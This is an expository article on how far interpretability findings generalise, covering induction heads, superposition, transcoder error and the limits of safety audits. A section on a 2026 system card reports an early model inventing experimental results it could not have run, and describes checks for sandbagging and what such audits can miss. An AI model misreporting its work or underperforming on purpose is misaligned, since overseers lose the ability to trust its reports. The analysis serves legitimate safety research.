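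The evidence supports the claim that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to end the line in "habit" instead, while steering at other positions had no effect on the final word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. This doesn't show that Haiku plans half of its rhymes, because in the other poems the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

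### Induction heads

Frozen attention prevents attribution graphs from explaining one of the best-known mechanisms in language models. Ameisen and colleagues give the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. In small models, the explanation is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each position.

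Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied dozens of transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Their work includes claims of very different scope:

- Every model they studied with at least two layers developed heads that behave this way on repeated sequences of random tokens. This is an existence claim about heads, made for each model in a sample.
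- The heads appear during the same short period of training in which a model gets much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. This is a correlation across training runs.
- Induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. This is a hypothesis about averages over text and about all transformers.

For the last claim, Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence only in small models without MLP layers. Their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational, and they called their case preliminary and indirect. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, describes the same work as six lines of evidence that induction heads "are a primary mechanism for in-context learning", which sounds more settled than the original.

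The name "induction head" describes what a head does on a test sequence, so a head with that name may do other things too. In Redwood Research's causal scrubbing test, the standard account of these heads failed to explain most of a small model's performance on repeated text.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tries to describe everything that one attention head in GPT-2 small does. The head is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. If earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head lowers that word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the score of "love" in favour of "war".

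To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. They then compared the average change in the model's predictions with the change from mean-ablating the whole head. The first change was about 23% as large as the second, so they credit copy suppression with about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

The paper describes copy suppression as the head's main role across the whole training distribution. The evidence is a ratio of averages, so the claim is about the distribution, not every input. The remaining 23% might come from other behaviour, or from copy suppression that the ablation removed by mistake. The head could also behave differently in a rare context without changing the average much. Still, the study covers far more varied text than the templates used to study the indirect-object circuit, so its result is better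 evidence of the head's usual behaviour.

### Findings on a complete set of inputs

Some tasks have so few inputs that researchers can check them all. One example is the modular-addition task described earlier, which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). In their account, the network represents each of the two numbers, a and b, as a set of angles, one for each of several frequencies k, and combines the angles. Each possible answer c then gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

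cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over the frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. With one frequency, the right answer barely wins, because the nearest wrong answers score 0.9985. With two frequencies, say 1 and 10, and equal weights, the smallest lead rises from 0.0015 to about 0.15, since a wrong answer that does well at one frequency does worse at the other. The trained network uses five frequencies.

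Three claims about this network have different support. Algebra proves that the ideal formula gives the right answer for every pair. Running the trained network on all 12,769 pairs would show whether it does too, and the result would be a universal claim. The claim that the network follows the formula internally has weaker support. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, measured how well the formula fits the activations, and ablated everything except the main frequencies. Because every input can be tested, averages from such tests have no sampling error, but they are still averages, and the formula fits only approximately.

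Ameisen and colleagues used a similar approach for ordinary addition in Haiku. They took all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted how active each relevant transcoder feature was on every pair. Within this domain, a plot describes the feature completely. The researchers used the plots to correct several labels they had based on samples of ordinary text. For example, one feature detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but they had thought it detected any sum ending in 5. It would respond to 36 + 59 but not to 37 + 58, although both equal 95.

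These plots support universal claims about the transcoder's features on the 10,000 prompts. The evidence that Haiku itself adds with the same steps is weaker and comes mainly from steering experiments on 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it gave 91.

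### Universality across models

In interpretability research, "universality" is the hypothesis that different models learn similar features and circuits. It generalizes across models, so it can hold without any claim about every input. The modular-addition result covers every input to one network, whereas the work on induction heads covers many networks but tests them on samples of text.

The evidence for universality is mixed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) notes that earlier work found successor heads, which move one step along an ordered sequence, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and several other models. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of addition features in Haiku and in their 18-layer model, though the smaller model's features were less precise.

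But other results suggest that mechanisms differ between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* also compares how models with about a billion parameters do the indirect-object task. The important heads and the type of attention pattern that matters both differ from model to model. Even identical training doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found the structure their explanation describes in only about half of the networks they trained.

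The order of the quantifiers also matters. "Every model has an induction head" allows each model to have a different head in a different place:

for every model, there is a head that copies in this way

The same distinction applies to inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature was active on only some of the prompts. So these two statements are different:

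for every prompt, there is a feature that promotes "during"

there is a feature that promotes "during" on every prompt

The second claim is false for these prompts and this transcoder, even if the first is true. Features also tended to become more specialized as the transcoder grew, and two features with different names may belong to the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generality they find as a lower bound.

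### Circuit papers from 2026

Several of the year's clearest results are counterexamples, which require only an existence claim. Examples include Chen, Jin and colleagues' two dissimilar circuits for the indirect-object task and Liu and Chen's planted pathways. The title *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* is also a negative claim, and one head whose attention pattern doesn't match its role would be enough to support it.

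Positive claims about shared or complete mechanisms are usually distributional. Makou, Niu and colleagues measured the average performance of their shared core of edges over prompts, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured the fraction of errors their larger circuit reproduced on one dataset. The universal claims come with proofs, as in Mishra, Khashabi and Liu's theorem on steering and Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits.

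### Proving that a feature cannot exist

A claim that a model lacks some mechanism is universal, because it must cover every component that could contain the mechanism and every input that could activate it. In a few cases, the architecture alone can prove such a claim. For example, Ameisen and colleagues show that no feature can detect in a single step that two digits add up to 5.

Before it applies its threshold, such a feature adds a number p(x) that depends on the first digit to a number q(y) that depends on the second. For any p and q,

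[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must exceed it too. The feature is then also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and the transcoder contains features that provide one, such as the feature for 6 plus 9. The proof covers all possible weights, but it assumes that information about the two digits arrives as a simple sum.

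### A universal quantifier over features

Behaviours like deception have no such simple definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped to rule out dangerous circuits by listing all of a model's features. Such a list would give them a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", a large step towards showing that certain types of circuits don't exist.

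The obstacle they studied is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network can store five features in two dimensions by giving them directions 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, its own direction reads 1, the two neighbouring directions read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. A threshold can remove the false readings of 0.31. But if the first and third features are active together, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive second feature reads 0.62. This has little effect on the network's performance if the two features rarely occur together, but such rare combinations are a serious problem for someone who wants to list what the network represents on every input.

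A list of features can support a claim that a circuit is absent only if the labels are correct and the list either includes every feature that affects behaviour or comes with a bound on the effect of any it omits. The claim also requires showing that no worrying feature takes part in the forbidden circuit on any input in the domain. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, so a deception feature is not a problem by itself.

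A dictionary is a set of features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has learned, and it can supply a list. It doesn't show that the list is complete. It describes an activation as

activation = sum of active features + error

In the largest transcoder for Haiku, the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. An error with 20% of an activation's squared length is about 45% as long as the activation, because √0.2 ≈ 0.45. A feature missing from the dictionary could be in that error.

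The error is also an average, and can be much larger on unusual prompts. Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues asked it for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model recognised the request as harmful. A safety audit has to cover prompts like this one. Rare features are also a difficulty, because the researchers trained their largest Haiku transcoder on about 16 billion tokens, and a feature that is active on one token in a billion would have occurred only about 16 times.

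Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training distribution could have learned a different function and make large errors elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues likewise wanted explanations that hold for "the full distribution (and off distribution)".

Researchers can search a dictionary completely. "No feature in this transcoder is active on all twelve 'during' prompts" is an absence claim that the researchers could check in full. But it covers only the transcoder and those twelve prompts, so it doesn't establish what Haiku represents.

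### What safety audits report as absent

A search that finds no problem can be evidence that none exists, depending on how likely it was to find one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism. If the method would detect the mechanism 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that probability only to about 7.7%. With a 99% detection rate, it would fall to about 0.1%. Lindsey and colleagues expected their own method to justify only "a very modest update" when it finds no problem.

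Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes an audit of the model's internals. The auditors used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at one token into a written description. An investigator based on Claude used these descriptions to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote.

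The audit found troubling behaviour, which Anthropic groups into ten patterns. In one example, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. Descriptions of its activations at those words indicated that it was inventing the experiment. Anthropic notes that earlier models showed similar patterns and concludes that none of the ten indicates a significant misalignment concern.

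The examples support existence claims, at least if the descriptions are accurate. The absence claim covers a limited set:

- **Inputs:** transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. If the model misbehaved without triggering the monitoring, the transcript would not be in the set.
- **Components:** activations that the investigator examined, as the autoencoder described them.
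- **Models:** an early snapshot, which supplied all the activations in the analysis, and not the final model.

The audit therefore can't show that the released model lacks a dangerous representation, or how common the ten patterns are.

A separate check in the same document supports a narrower but more precise claim. Anthropic looked for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, in randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. 500 came from automated chemical and biological tests of a version without safeguards, and 300 from automated cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5.1. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the samples are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of such transcripts that would get a higher rating is about 0.6% for the first set and 1% for the second. These are distributional claims about what the grader can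 recognise in the text, so they don't cover sandbagging that looks like an honest mistake.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". This covers only properties that the company's assessments could reveal. A problem already known from earlier models would not contradict the claim, because it is limited to new properties.

### The findings compared

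| Finding | Inputs | Components | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall of a state capital | One prompt and close variants | Some groups of features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graph and steering |
| Planned rhymes | About half of the poems examined | Some features at the line break | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs and steering |
| What the addition features respond to | All 10,000 pairs from 0 to 99 | Each feature plotted | Transcoders for two models | Exhaustive plots |
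| Induction heads exist | Samples of repeated random tokens | At least one head per model | Every model studied with two or more layers | Attention patterns and copying tests |
| Induction heads cause most in-context learning | Average over text | All induction heads together | Hypothesis about all transformers | Ablation in small models, mostly correlation in large ones |
| Copy suppression | Average over web text | One head | GPT-2 small | Ablation |
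| Modular addition: right answers | All 12,769 pairs, if someone runs them | The whole network | One network | Exhaustive testing |
| Modular addition: internal algorithm | Averages over the pairs | The main frequencies | One network studied in detail | Weights, fit and ablation |
| Indirect-object circuit | Average over template sentences | 26 heads | GPT-2 small | Ablation |
| Accurate circuits need not be unique | Accuracy over a set of prompts | At least two circuits | GPT-2 | Search and zero ablation |
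| Steered activations match no prompt | Every prompt | The steered residual stream | Almost every random initialization of a class of transformers | Proof |
| Certified circuits | Every point in small regions | Everything outside the circuit, jointly | One image network at a time | Proof by a verifier |
| No one-step detector for a sum of 5 | Every pair of digits | Every feature that adds its two inputs | Any weights | Proof |
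| No significant misalignment concern in Mythos 5.1's internals | Flagged transcripts | The activations examined | An early snapshot | Written descriptions of activations and human review |
| No sandbagging seen in Mythos 5.1 | Random samples of 500 and 300 test transcripts | None; the check used only text | A version without safeguards and Mythos 5.1 | Ratings by a grader model |
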